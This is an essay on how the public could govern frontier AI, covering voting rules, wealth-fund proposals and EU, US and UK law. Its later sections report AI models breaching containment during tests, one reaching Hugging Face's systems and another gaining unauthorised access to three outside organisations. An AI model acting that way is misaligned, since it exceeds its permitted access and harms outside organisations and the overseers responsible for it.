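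In a hypothetical case, a data centre would add $500 a year to the electricity bills of 20,000 households in one county and save five million customers elsewhere $1.50 a year each. With one vote per household and one per customer, the customers win by 250 to 1. If votes are weighted by the dollars each voter stands to gain or lose, the county wins, because its households would lose $10 million in total and the customers would gain $7.5 million. But if the saving is $2.50 each, the customers would gain $12.5 million and they win again. The outcome depends on a difference of one dollar per customer, which nobody could estimate reliably in advance. When people vote for their own interests, weighting by dollars picks the option with the larger total gain, so it protects a minority only when its combined loss exceeds the majority's combined gain.

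Dollars may be the wrong measure anyway, since $500 matters more to a poor household than to a rich one. Mark Warren, in another chapter of the volume edited by Fung and Gray, would count only interests that bear on people's ability to develop and govern their own lives. Being crowded out of a new film would not count, and presumably neither would a saving of $1.50. The county would then decide alone, but that outcome would still depend on someone having set the threshold above $1.50.

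Goodin notes that we can't just ask people how much they have at stake, because they would exaggerate to get more votes. One alternative is to give everyone the same number of points each year to spread over decisions as they like. Goodin prefers giving each person one vote for representatives who deal with many subjects, since people with little at stake in one matter will have more in another. He concedes that this may fail for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board. An agency that only licensed AI models would have the same problem.

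Weighted votes also have an unattractive history. In Swedish and Finnish local elections, voters once had between 1 and 100 votes depending on how much tax they paid, and defenders of such systems argued that the rich had more at stake. Lagerspetz does not think a better measure of people's stakes would solve the problem. Before anyone can assign weights, people have to agree on what the issue is, whose interests it affects and how much, and how to balance those interests fairly, and politics is mostly about these questions. Someone who thinks a model could kill millions is unlikely to agree on the weights with someone who thinks it is a slightly better search engine.

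### Children and people not yet born

A child who is eight in 2026 may live with today's decisions about AI for another eighty years, far longer than most of the people now making them. Lowering the voting age, as Austria did to sixteen, helps only older children. Somebody else has to act on behalf of younger children and people not yet born.

In a paper in *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*, edited by Bowman (2022), Arrhenius considers "guardian angels", each of whom would vote in the interests of one future person. Lagerspetz accepts that such representatives might improve decisions, but he denies that having them lets the unborn participate, because the unborn can neither appoint nor dismiss them. Future people may also vastly outnumber the living, so their angels could win every vote on which they agreed. Arrhenius finds that some versions of the all-affected principle,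 combined with guardian angels, lead to total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. Few people who ask for the young to be represented have in mind a view on which a larger population can be better even if each person in it is worse off.

The angels might disagree about whether to delay a powerful model. A delay could prevent a disaster or postpone a cure, and people born in 2060 have an interest in avoiding the disaster and in having the cure.

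In another paper in the same volume, Axel Gosseries examines whether older people's votes should count for less. He finds the idea somewhat plausible at first but concludes that it faces serious and perhaps insurmountable objections. Reducing the weight of older people's votes would also do nothing for people born after all current voters have died.

A more modest option is an official who speaks for future people but has no vote. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations. For frontier AI, such an official might be most useful with the right to demand a review before a developer publishes a model's weights, because later generations can't recall copies of the weights the way they can repeal a law.

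AI systems themselves might one day have a claim to a say. In another paper in the volume, Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg argue that neither the all-affected nor the all-subjected principle excludes AI systems as such. These systems would have to meet standards of agency and of having interests that matter, and the paper leaves open whether they ever will.

### The Californian model and the county's data centre

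Answers to the question of who should have a say differ most over a model that a Californian company releases worldwide, and least over a data centre whose burdens fall on one county while its output is sold everywhere.

| Who has a say | Model released from California | Data centre in one county |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone affected, with equal votes | Users and bystanders worldwide, probably through representatives in a new global body | Residents and customers, with residents heavily outnumbered |
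| Everyone affected, weighted by stakes | Mainly people likely to gain or lose a lot, such as patients of badly protected hospitals | Mainly residents, unless the customers' small gains add up to more |
| Everyone bound by the rules | The developer and people living under Californian and US law | People living under the county's laws, and the company |
| Members of an existing state | American voters, through Congress or California's legislature; other countries by treaty | Voters in the county, the state or the whole country |

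The last entry for the data centre is vague because membership of a state doesn't settle which level of government should decide. Miller's example is Oxford City Council, which decides on rubbish collection but not on health services. A county is the natural choice if noise and water are the main concerns. If the country is short of computing power, the national legislature has an argument for overriding the county, and local residents would then be a small minority of the electorate.

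County lines can also exclude people whom a decision affects. Sweden built its Barsebäck nuclear plant just across the water from Copenhagen, and the Danes, who would arguably have borne most of the burden of a serious accident, had almost no democratic influence over the site. A household just over the county line from a data centre is in a similar position if it can hear the cooling fans but can't vote. The all-affected principle would include that household, but a rule based on residence would do so only if the decision moved up to the state.

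In the case of the model, only the all-affected principle gives the patients in Kenya a vote. Applying it would require a global body that doesn't exist and voting weights between countries that nobody has agreed on. Under the all-subjected principle or state membership, an American legislature could still let foreigners submit evidence before a release or challenge a licence afterwards. Lagerspetz's right to be heard would support both measures, and neither would change who votes.

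## Choosing what an equal say requires

Even if lawmakers settled the boundary problem and gave hospital patients in Kenya and California a say over the release of a frontier model, they would still have to decide what makes one person's say equal to another's. The word "egalitarian" can refer to equal votes, equal opportunity for influence, equal consideration of interests, equal access to AI, or fair shares of its gains.

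An AI tool for discovering drugs can show how the five differ in practice. In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) point out that only a small group, mainly pharmaceutical researchers, would benefit greatly from using such a tool, while others could use it to find toxins for chemical weapons. They suggest that researchers could use the tool in a controlled setting and make the resulting medicines available to anyone in need. Suppose a country adopts this policy by referendum. Before the vote, the health ministry publishes a study that values a year of healthy life the same for everyone, and drug companies outspend patients' groups on advertising by a hundred to one.

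| Kind of equality | What it requires | Does the policy satisfy it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal votes | Each vote counts the same when the group decides | Yes; every adult had one vote |
| Equal opportunity for influence | People can affect the outcome to a similar degree if they try, whatever their wealth | No; the companies drowned out the patients |
| Equal consideration of interests | Decision-makers give similar interests the same weight, whoever holds them | Yes, if the ministry's study shaped the policy |
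| Equal access to AI | Everyone can use the system | No; only approved researchers can |
| Fair shares of the gains | Everyone gets a just part of the benefits | Partly; anyone in need gets the medicines, but the companies keep the profits |

The failure on access is deliberate, and most people would probably accept it, because giving everyone the tool would also give it to poisoners. The failure on influence is harder to excuse because it makes no one safer.

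In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), the American philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that people need an equal say in common decisions, not just fair consideration of their interests. A conscientious official could weigh everybody's interests fairly without asking anyone, and a lab could claim to do the same. But people disagree about what is good for them, and the judgments of those in charge tend to favour their own interests. Christiano therefore holds that people must be able to see that others treat them as equals, which an equal say allows. People can't easily check whether an executive gave their safety due weight against a rival's launch date, but they can check whether they had a vote on a model's release.

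Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny, also American philosophers, start from how people relate to one another. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), Anderson argued that egalitarians should aim to end oppression, not to compensate everyone for bad luck. In *Rule Over None II* (2014), Kolodny argued that democracy matters as part of a society in which nobody ranks above anybody else. If they are right, a company could send every adult a free subscription and a generous cheque and still treat them as inferiors by keeping every key decision to itself. A lab might reply that it rules nobody, because people can refuse to deal with it. That reply is more convincing for the lab's customers than for people harmed without ever dealing with it, such as the patients of a clinic that a customer robs.

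### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies were promising to democratise AI long before Altman's post, and they meant different things by it. Seger and colleagues found four meanings.

Democratising the use of AI means making it cheap and easy for many people to use. Microsoft promised to take AI "from the ivory towers" and make it accessible to all. Democratising development means letting more people help to build AI. More than 1,000 volunteers worldwide spent a year making BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. The start-up Hugging Face coordinated them, and the French government funded the work. Democratising profits means sharing them more widely. Under a proposal called the Windfall Clause, a company would commit in advance to donating part of its profits in any year in which they exceeded a set share of world output, such as 1 percent. Democratising governance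 means giving more people influence over decisions about whether and how to use, develop and share AI, and who may do so.

Democratising the use and the development of AI are both ways of widening access, and democratising its profits is a question of fair shares. Votes, influence and the weighing of interests all come under the fourth meaning, governance. A company can therefore democratise AI in the first three meanings without giving anyone outside it any right to make decisions about it.

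The four can also conflict. If voters want to restrict a dangerous model, carrying out their wishes reduces access to it and keeps outside developers from working on it. Seger and colleagues think governance takes precedence in such cases, because spreading use, development or profits is valuable only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. This is a good answer to who should settle the conflict, but it doesn't guarantee a fair result. A majority with good doctors nearby could vote to ban an AI medical adviser that people in remote villages rely on. Seger and colleagues partly allow for this by counting constitutional protection for minorities among democratic processes.

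Researchers are often vague about which meaning they intend. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) examined papers on language processing and machine learning that use the word "democratisation", and found that 75 percent stated no goal for it and 59 percent did not explain how it would come about. The stated goals were mainly wider access and use. Seger and colleagues would prefer people who mean only this to say "broad accessibility". They also quote an earlier statement by Altman that lists access to AGI and its governance as separate things to be shared fairly, so he has distinguished the two for years.

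### Whether users already have control

Some people in the industry think wide access gives the public control. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI when it released Stable Diffusion, an image generator anyone could download and modify. He argued that people need to build AI for themselves, because nobody knows what is best for people in Vietnam "besides the Vietnamese". He also warned against "a centralised, unelected entity controlling the most powerful technology in the world".

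User choice is probably a better method than voting for settling tone, language and most other default behaviour. A user who dislikes a chatbot's manner can change its settings or switch to a competitor the same afternoon, while a voter who dislikes a regulator may have to wait years for an election. A Vietnamese developer with a copy of the weights can adapt a model to local needs without asking a company in California for permission. User choice also lets people with different tastes have what they want, whereas a vote gives everybody what the majority wants.

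It fails when the effects fall on somebody other than the user. The attacker who stole 6,000 patient records in the earlier example was a user too, and the model worked well for him. He would still have had access to it if every one of those patients had cancelled a subscription in protest. Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, compare AI to a 1950s laboratory kit that let children measure the radioactivity of uranium. Parents were free not to buy one, but that did not protect them from the radioactive material in other people's homes.

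Individual choices can also lead users to an outcome they don't want. A job applicant may wish that nobody used AI to write applications, but she will use it if her rivals do, and they will do the same. All of them could prefer a rule against it, but none can bring that about by choosing a different product. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues argue in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) that democratic governance is particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society. Both the thefts and the job applications seem to fit that description.

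Publishing a model's weights gives many people control over how they use the model, but the company has still decided on everyone's behalf that all of them, including criminals, should have it. Seger and colleagues note that when Mostaque defended open release as a way to spread control, he did not say how such a decision should be made or who should make it.

### Proposals for sharing the gains

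In April 2026 OpenAI published a policy paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* summarises its proposals, which include a "Right to AI", meaning affordable and widespread access, and a national Public Wealth Fund that would give all citizens a share in AI-driven growth. The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay* reports that the fund would hold long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns directly to citizens, whatever their starting wealth. OpenAI's paper leaves policymakers and AI companies to decide how to finance the fund. In the paper, OpenAI concedes that the gains could otherwise concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI".

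OpenAI lists mechanisms for public input into how AI systems are designed and aligned as a separate item, so a government could adopt the fund and the right of access without them. OpenAI consulted people about the proposals by email, and its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in June that the company had stopped taking submissions after more than 400 responses. It said others could choose among the ideas "through the democratic process", so in principle it leaves the decision to governments and voters.

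Amodei has also suggested ways to support people if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), these suggestions include a universal basic income, which governments could finance by taxing the relevant companies or raising capital gains tax.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, goes much further. It would require companies with at least $200 million a year in AI sales to pay a one-time tax of 50 percent of their equity, in shares, to a public fund. Sanders values the fund at about $7 trillion and wants it to pay out 5 percent a year, or $350 billion. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, that comes to just over $1,000 each, though the bill would also allow spending on health care, education and housing.

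The first payments could be much smaller. Roll Call reports that the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms don't yet make a profit, and an unprofitable company can hardly pay out 5 percent of its market value every year. Roll Call also said the bill was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress.

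One Project, an organisation that campaigns for economic democracy, proposes an AI dividend in *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. The money would come from every industry that AI transforms, not only from the labs. The public would decide how to spend it through participatory budgeting, in which residents rather than politicians choose what public money pays for. Porto Alegre in Brazil did this for three decades, with up to $160 million in a single year. Residents might spend the AI dividend on retraining, child care or a universal income.

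### Whether a share of the income carries a decision right

Income by itself gives its recipients no power over the business that produces it. Alaska's public wealth fund, which the state built from oil revenue, paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025. The payment gave them no vote on where to drill. Alaskans can influence drilling through state elections, but they could do that before the fund existed. One Project's dividend would give people more power than Alaska's because they would vote on how to spend the money. They could choose to build nurseries, for example, but the dividend would give them no say over the next AI training run.

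OpenAI's structure shows that income from a company can be separated from control of it. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns about 26 percent of the company's equity, but its control comes from a separate class of governance stock, according to Fortune (2026). The foundation could sell all of that equity and still control the board, and the buyer would receive only the income.

The US government has influenced when OpenAI released a model without owning any of the company. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 in 2026 at the government's request, after the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reportedly warned Altman not to release the model without prior approval. Six days later, news broke that OpenAI was discussing a 5 percent government stake. With ordinary shares, that stake would carry about 5 percent of the votes, and the other shareholders could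 outvote the government on everything, including the kind of delay that the warning had already secured.

Sanders's bill deliberately gives the public control as well as income. An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares, and Sanders told reporters he wanted the public to be able "to stand up and say no". Half the votes would be enough to block any motion that needs a majority, but not to pass one. But shareholders usually vote on directors and mergers, not on whether to release a model, so the commission would have to work mostly through company boards, which would be slower than a regulator's order to stop.

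Citizens would hold this power only indirectly. The president would nominate the seven commissioners from a list that Congress provides, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. The commission would have to promote worker welfare, public safety and financial solvency, and these goals could conflict. If halting a dangerous model cut the value of the fund by a tenth, the annual payout would fall by about $100 per person, and some voters would notice that loss sooner than any disaster the halt had prevented.

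A government that profits from a company has a reason to go easy on it, especially if its stake is too small to control anything. Companies may welcome a public stake for this reason. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may be seeking insurance against regulation, among other things. One Project tries to avoid this leniency by asking for a governing share as well as a dividend, held by public institutions independent of any administration. The governing share could be a golden share, which carries special powers such as a veto, however little of the company it represents.

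### The social choice approach

Even a public body with real power needs a way to turn many people's opinions into one decision. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of ways to do this. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues applied it to AI in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (May 2026). They argue that other people have a legitimate interest in choices developers make throughout a system's development, from whether to build it for a given purpose to what data it learns from, what it optimises for and whether it is ready for use. At each point, the people affected could give their preferences, and a known rule could combine them.

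Their model of a finished system is simple. An AI system *f* receives a request *X* from a user, together with the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of *n* stakeholders, and produces an output *Y*:

*f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ) = *Y*

For a fixed request, choosing an AI system's output has the same form as an election, with the stakeholders as voters and the possible outputs as candidates. Theorists judge election rules by axioms, properties that a good rule should have, and Bachmann and colleagues apply several of them to AI. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who holds which preference. Participation means that nobody gets a worse result by stating a preference than by staying silent. Unanimity means that the system never picks an output if everybody prefers another available one.

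Anonymity is the closest of these axioms to equal votes, but the paper shows that a system can satisfy it while ignoring all its stakeholders, because such a system treats them all the same. Anonymity also rules out giving more weight to people with more at stake, as some philosophers want to do. Bachmann and colleagues are therefore more interested in axioms that require stakeholders to have some real effect on the result.

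No complex AI system will satisfy an axiom every time, so the paper proposes counting the failures. A tester could run a system on many requests, with and without each stakeholder's preferences, and record how often stakeholders were worse off for having stated their preferences. If everyone prefers what the system does when it ignores all their preferences, the method of collecting them has made matters worse. The paper doesn't run these tests.

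The paper suggests that stakeholders agree in advance on what a system must achieve to be authorised. They could choose the measures by a vote with several winners and set the pass mark at the median of their answers. In the example of the model that helped novices break into hospital networks, five groups each name the highest success rate among novices that they would tolerate, and their answers are 1, 2, 5, 10 and 60 percent. The median is 5 percent and the average is 15.6 percent. In the developer's test, 5 of 40 novices (12.5 percent) got in with the model and its safeguards, so the model fails by the median but passes by the average. The most permissive group could raise the average to 23.6 percent by answering 100 instead of 60, but the median would stay at 5 percent.

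Bachmann and colleagues mostly acknowledge the limits of their approach. They don't specify who the stakeholders are, and they want a democratic process to settle how much weight each group gets, which leads back to the boundary problem. They also don't count the developer as a stakeholder, because it ultimately decides what the system does. Their tests could therefore reveal that a company ignores the public, but couldn't force it to act on the public's views.

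### How the order of votes can decide the winner

Equal votes can fail even when the developer has to obey the result. Suppose the earlier citizens' assembly of 150 adults now makes a binding decision. The assembly can choose a full release, a limited release to vetted users such as hospital security teams, or a halt. Its members fall into three groups of 50.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
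| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eager | Release | Limited release | Halt |
| Cautious | Limited release | Halt | Release |
| Sceptical | Halt | Release | Limited release |

The eager members want the model as soon as possible. The cautious members want defenders to have it before attackers do. The sceptical members would rather nobody had it, but they expect a limited release to leak, giving the model to criminals before most defenders have it. Their fear is reasonable, because Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023 and the weights leaked a week later, as Seger and colleagues recount.

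The assembly compares the options two at a time. Release beats limited release by 100 votes to 50, because the eager and sceptical groups prefer it. Limited release beats a halt by 100 to 50, with the votes of the eager and cautious groups. But a halt also beats release by 100 to 50, because the cautious and sceptical groups prefer it. The majority's preferences form a cycle even though each member's ranking is consistent. The French mathematician Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

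Assemblies often deal with several options by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the third. Here, that lets whoever sets the order choose the result:

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Final result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limited release or halt | Limited release | Limited release or release | Release |
| Release or halt | Halt | Halt or limited release | Limited release |
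| Release or limited release | Release | Release or halt | Halt |

The option that the chair holds back until the second vote always wins. Members who expected this could vote tactically. In the first row, for example, the cautious group could back a halt in the first vote to avoid a release, and the halt would then win. But if everyone voted tactically, only the order that produces each result would change, and a chair who expected this could still get any of the three results.

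A single ballot doesn't solve the problem either. If each member gives two points to a first choice, one to a second and none to a third, every option gets 150 points. Any rule that treats all members alike and all options alike must leave the three options tied, so something else has to break the tie. A standing rule to halt after a tie would favour the sceptical group, and a rule to release would favour the eager one.

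Such cycles don't arise in every dispute. If all members saw limited release as a compromise between the other two options, nobody would rank it last, and the majority's preferences could not form a cycle. The assembly's cycle arises because the sceptical group ranks limited release last. This ranking may be fairly common with AI, since a compromise can look worse than either extreme to someone who fears leaks or a powerful tool that only a chosen few can use.

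Whoever writes the ballot has even more power than the person who orders the votes. A developer that wanted a full release could offer the assembly only a choice between full and limited release, and full release would win by 100 to 50. If the ballot offered only full release and a halt, the same members would choose the halt by 100 to 50. If the members controlled the agenda, as Dahl required, they could restore the missing option. That would bring back the cycle, so they would need to have agreed on a method for breaking it before anyone knew whom that method would favour.

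## Giving power to legislatures and regulators

Legislatures partly solve the problem of the cycle in the assembly of 150 through standing rules, which fix the order of votes before anyone knows what a bill will contain and so give a chair less room to pick the winner. Members usually vote on amendments first and on the whole bill last, so the final vote is between the amended bill and existing law. But this order can favor existing law. If 150 legislators held the assembly's views and no law yet restricted releases, they would choose a limited release over a halt, and then existing law over a limited release. The developer could then release the model to everyone, although 100 of the 150 would rather have halted it.

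Legislatures are still the obvious place to start, because voters can remove their members and companies have to obey the laws they pass.

### The chain from voters to a company

Voters elect legislators, the legislators pass a statute that gives an agency powers, and the agency uses those powers on a company. Voters' control over the company can weaken at each step.

An election covers every subject at once. A voter who wants the state to license frontier models may have to choose between a candidate who agrees with her on licensing and one who agrees with her on everything else. But an AI company can concentrate its money on the one subject it cares about, and several do so through super PACs.

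A bill can pass a legislature and still not become law. In 2024 both chambers of California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it set stringent standards based on model size without adequately considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Voters elected Newsom too, so the veto was hardly undemocratic, but California still has no such ban.

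A statute can also give an agency a power but not the staff to use it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the European Union's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 staff when its enforcement powers were about to begin. Under most such laws, an agency "may" act, so its officials can also decline to.

Voters can punish some agencies much more easily than others for declining to act. Californians directly elect the attorney general, who enforces the state's frontier AI law. In the EU, national governments nominate the members of the European Commission, which enforces the AI Act. The elected Parliament has never dismissed the Commission. Doing so takes two-thirds of the votes cast and removes all the commissioners, including those responsible for unrelated areas such as farming and trade.

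When an agency regulates a company, the company knows far more about its models than the agency does, and sometimes even the company doesn't know enough. OpenAI's engineers took from May to July 2026 to understand the traffic that led to the Hugging Face breach, so a regulator asking about it in June would probably have learned little. A company that dislikes an order can also contest it in court or leave the market.

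### What European law allows

The EU's AI Act comes closest to giving a public body power over a frontier model. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to European Commission guidance. European voters therefore have some very indirect influence over models that Californian companies build, but the patients in Kenya have none.

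The Commission acts through its AI Office, and its powers increase in severity:

1. It can demand documents and information, and must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers (the European Commission's *Article 91* sets out the procedure).
2. If the documents are insufficient, or if it suspects a systemic risk, meaning a danger on a European scale from one of the most capable models, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, it can ask for access to the source code and appoint independent experts to do the work.
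3. It can ask the company to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. It can fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as the European Commission's *Article 101* provides.

The third power, which looks like a power to stop, might not stop every developer. The European Commission's *Article 93* uses the word "request", but a company that refuses risks a fine of up to €1.5 billion if its turnover is €50 billion. A developer that expected to earn more than that by staying on the market might pay the fine and wait for the next request.

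The power covers only a model's presence on the European market, so a developer could withdraw the model there and go on selling it elsewhere. Recalling a model whose weights are public would not retrieve copies already downloaded. Developers must notify the Commission when they know they are building one of the most advanced models, as a European Commission answer on enforcement explains, but the Act does not require the Commission's consent before a release.

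The Act's coverage of training and internal use is the most doubtful. Its definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 101 Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Read literally, this definition leaves some of the most important decisions outside the Act.

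Three other bodies have a role, but none of them can overrule the Commission. The AI Board has one representative from each member state, and the AI Office attends its meetings without a vote, according to Springlex's *Article 65 Establishment and structure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board*. The AI Office must consult the Board before evaluating a model. Under *Article 66 tasks of the board*, the Board also gives opinions on formal warnings about general-purpose models. A scientific panel of independent experts issues those warnings and can ask the Commission to demand information from a company. An advisory forum of businesses, academics and civil society groups gives technical advice to the Board and the Commission.

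Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, describes a tool that lets any person or organisation report a suspected breach to the AI Office, as well as separate channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other firms' models. A complaint is a weak form of the right to propose, since the Commission decides whether to pursue it. The right of appeal favours companies. A company can ask the EU's Court of Justice to cancel or reduce a fine, but outsiders who want to challenge a Commission decision addressed to a company generally have to show that it concerns them directly and individually. One of millions of possible victims could hardly show that.

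### Who wrote the detailed rules

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. A code of practice supplies much of it. The AI Office organised the drafting in 2024 and 2025, and independent experts chaired four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on successive drafts. Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that this gave developers privileged access.

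The code is voluntary. According to the Commission, most of the relevant developers have signed it, and the others must show that they comply in another way. But no elected legislator voted on its text, so voters have the least say over the part of the rules that most affects developers' daily work. A practical reason for this is that a parliament can't rewrite a statute every time a testing method goes out of date. The drafting was also more open than it is for a company's own safety policy, though participants could only give comments, and the chairs decided what to do with them.

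### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some of the most advanced developers had to explain how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations. The AI Office separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that doesn't answer a request can expect a second one, and a fine if it ignores that too.

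That summer, besides OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had helped to steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a corporate blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told journalists that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in response to specific incidents.

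Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel, whose members took up their posts in June, contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the companies had to describe every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether it affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since.

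The dispute is now over whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents this as the first test of the Act's limits. Several lawyers think the research exemption applies because the incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that unnamed people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the breaches could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The lawyers have the plainer reading of the definition. But if they are right, the Act would not apply until a developer put its model on sale, even if the developer had accidentally broken into a hospital's computer systems while testing that model.

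On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. It had not yet opened any formal investigations, but could do so that month or in January. It is known to have used only its powers of review in this case, though four months is a short time in which to judge a regulator, and a careful one starts by asking questions.

### California, New York and Congress

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, places its heaviest duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a safety report with each new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours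 if someone's life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised roughly $80 billion in its stock market debut.

SB 53 makes some of an AI developer's promises binding. The developer writes its own framework, but once it has promised to run a certain test, skipping the test is illegal. It can weaken the promise later if it publishes the change and its reasons. The law gives nobody outside the company the power to block a release. SB 53 also covers internal use, where European law is uncertain, because large developers must summarize for the state the catastrophic risks they find in that use.

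*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach as a way out of a dilemma. If legislators act early, they may entrench bad rules, and if they wait, the harm may come first. California therefore requires companies to produce evidence that later laws can use. This is a sensible reason to begin with disclosure, but it depends on someone passing those later laws, and the report accepts that SB 53 should not be the final law on the subject.

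New York's legislature went further in 2025 by passing the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to SB 53. The final version, which applies from January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In both California and New York, the legislature approved a limit on releases and the governor kept it out of the law.

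In September 2026 California added a second law, SB 813, which sets criteria for designating independent organisations to verify AI systems. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that these organisations can assess systems and models. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars anyone not on it from carrying out audits that state law requires. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. The laws give auditors the right to review AI systems but not to keep a model off the market.

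The victims of an incident may have even less information. OpenAI wants the law to require prompt written notice to any organisation if a model, during development, gets past the organisation's security and reaches its protected systems or confidential information. Hugging Face would have been entitled to notice under this rule. Lehane says OpenAI had advocated the requirement in California, alongside its support for SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. He calls the strategy "reverse federalism", in which states converge on the same safeguards and Congress then writes them into national law.

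Congress had not done so by the November 2026 elections, although Lehane had urged it to act before it adjourned and said there were several serious proposals. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027, and the law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. A bill will still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. A federal law could also weaken control if it overrode state laws and replaced SB 53 with something milder.

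The federal government has some power over frontier AI even without a statute. In 2026, a warning from the commerce secretary reportedly led OpenAI to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. The warning may have been wise, but no frontier AI law set a test for when to issue it, required the government to give reasons or gave anyone a right to challenge it. A government that can stop a dangerous model this way can also stop one whose answers it dislikes, or exempt a favoured company.

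### The ten gaps in British law

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best-known public bodies for testing frontier models, but the country has no statute on frontier AI for it to enforce. In 2024, MPs were concerned by suggestions that some developers had not given the institute access to their models before release, according to Wired-Gov. Access still depended on the companies' goodwill in November 2026. That month, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's arrangements.

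Half of the gaps concern information. The government has no legal right of access to models, developers don't have to produce safety evidence before a release or report incidents, nobody independently verifies their safety claims, and whistleblowers have too little protection. Three more concern the government's power to control training, containment and use inside the company, to control irreversible releases such as publishing weights, and to restrict or halt deployment. The other two are that nobody has defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable, and that people who are harmed have inadequate means of redress.

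The lack of power to block a model is the most important gap, because closing the others would achieve much less without it. If the institute tested the model that helped novices break into hospital networks and judged it unsafe, it could tell the developer and the minister. But if the developer disagreed, no frontier AI law would let the institute or the minister keep the model off the British market. The committee says that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action when public and company assessments of safety differ.

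Even with such a power, ministers would have limited control, because companies based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. A British order could restrict supply in Britain but not training in California, and a criminal abroad could still use the model against a hospital in Leeds. This is one reason the committee is interested in a global convention. An order that covers only Britain could still protect people from harms that come through British customers, and a government with a large market can bargain over access to it.

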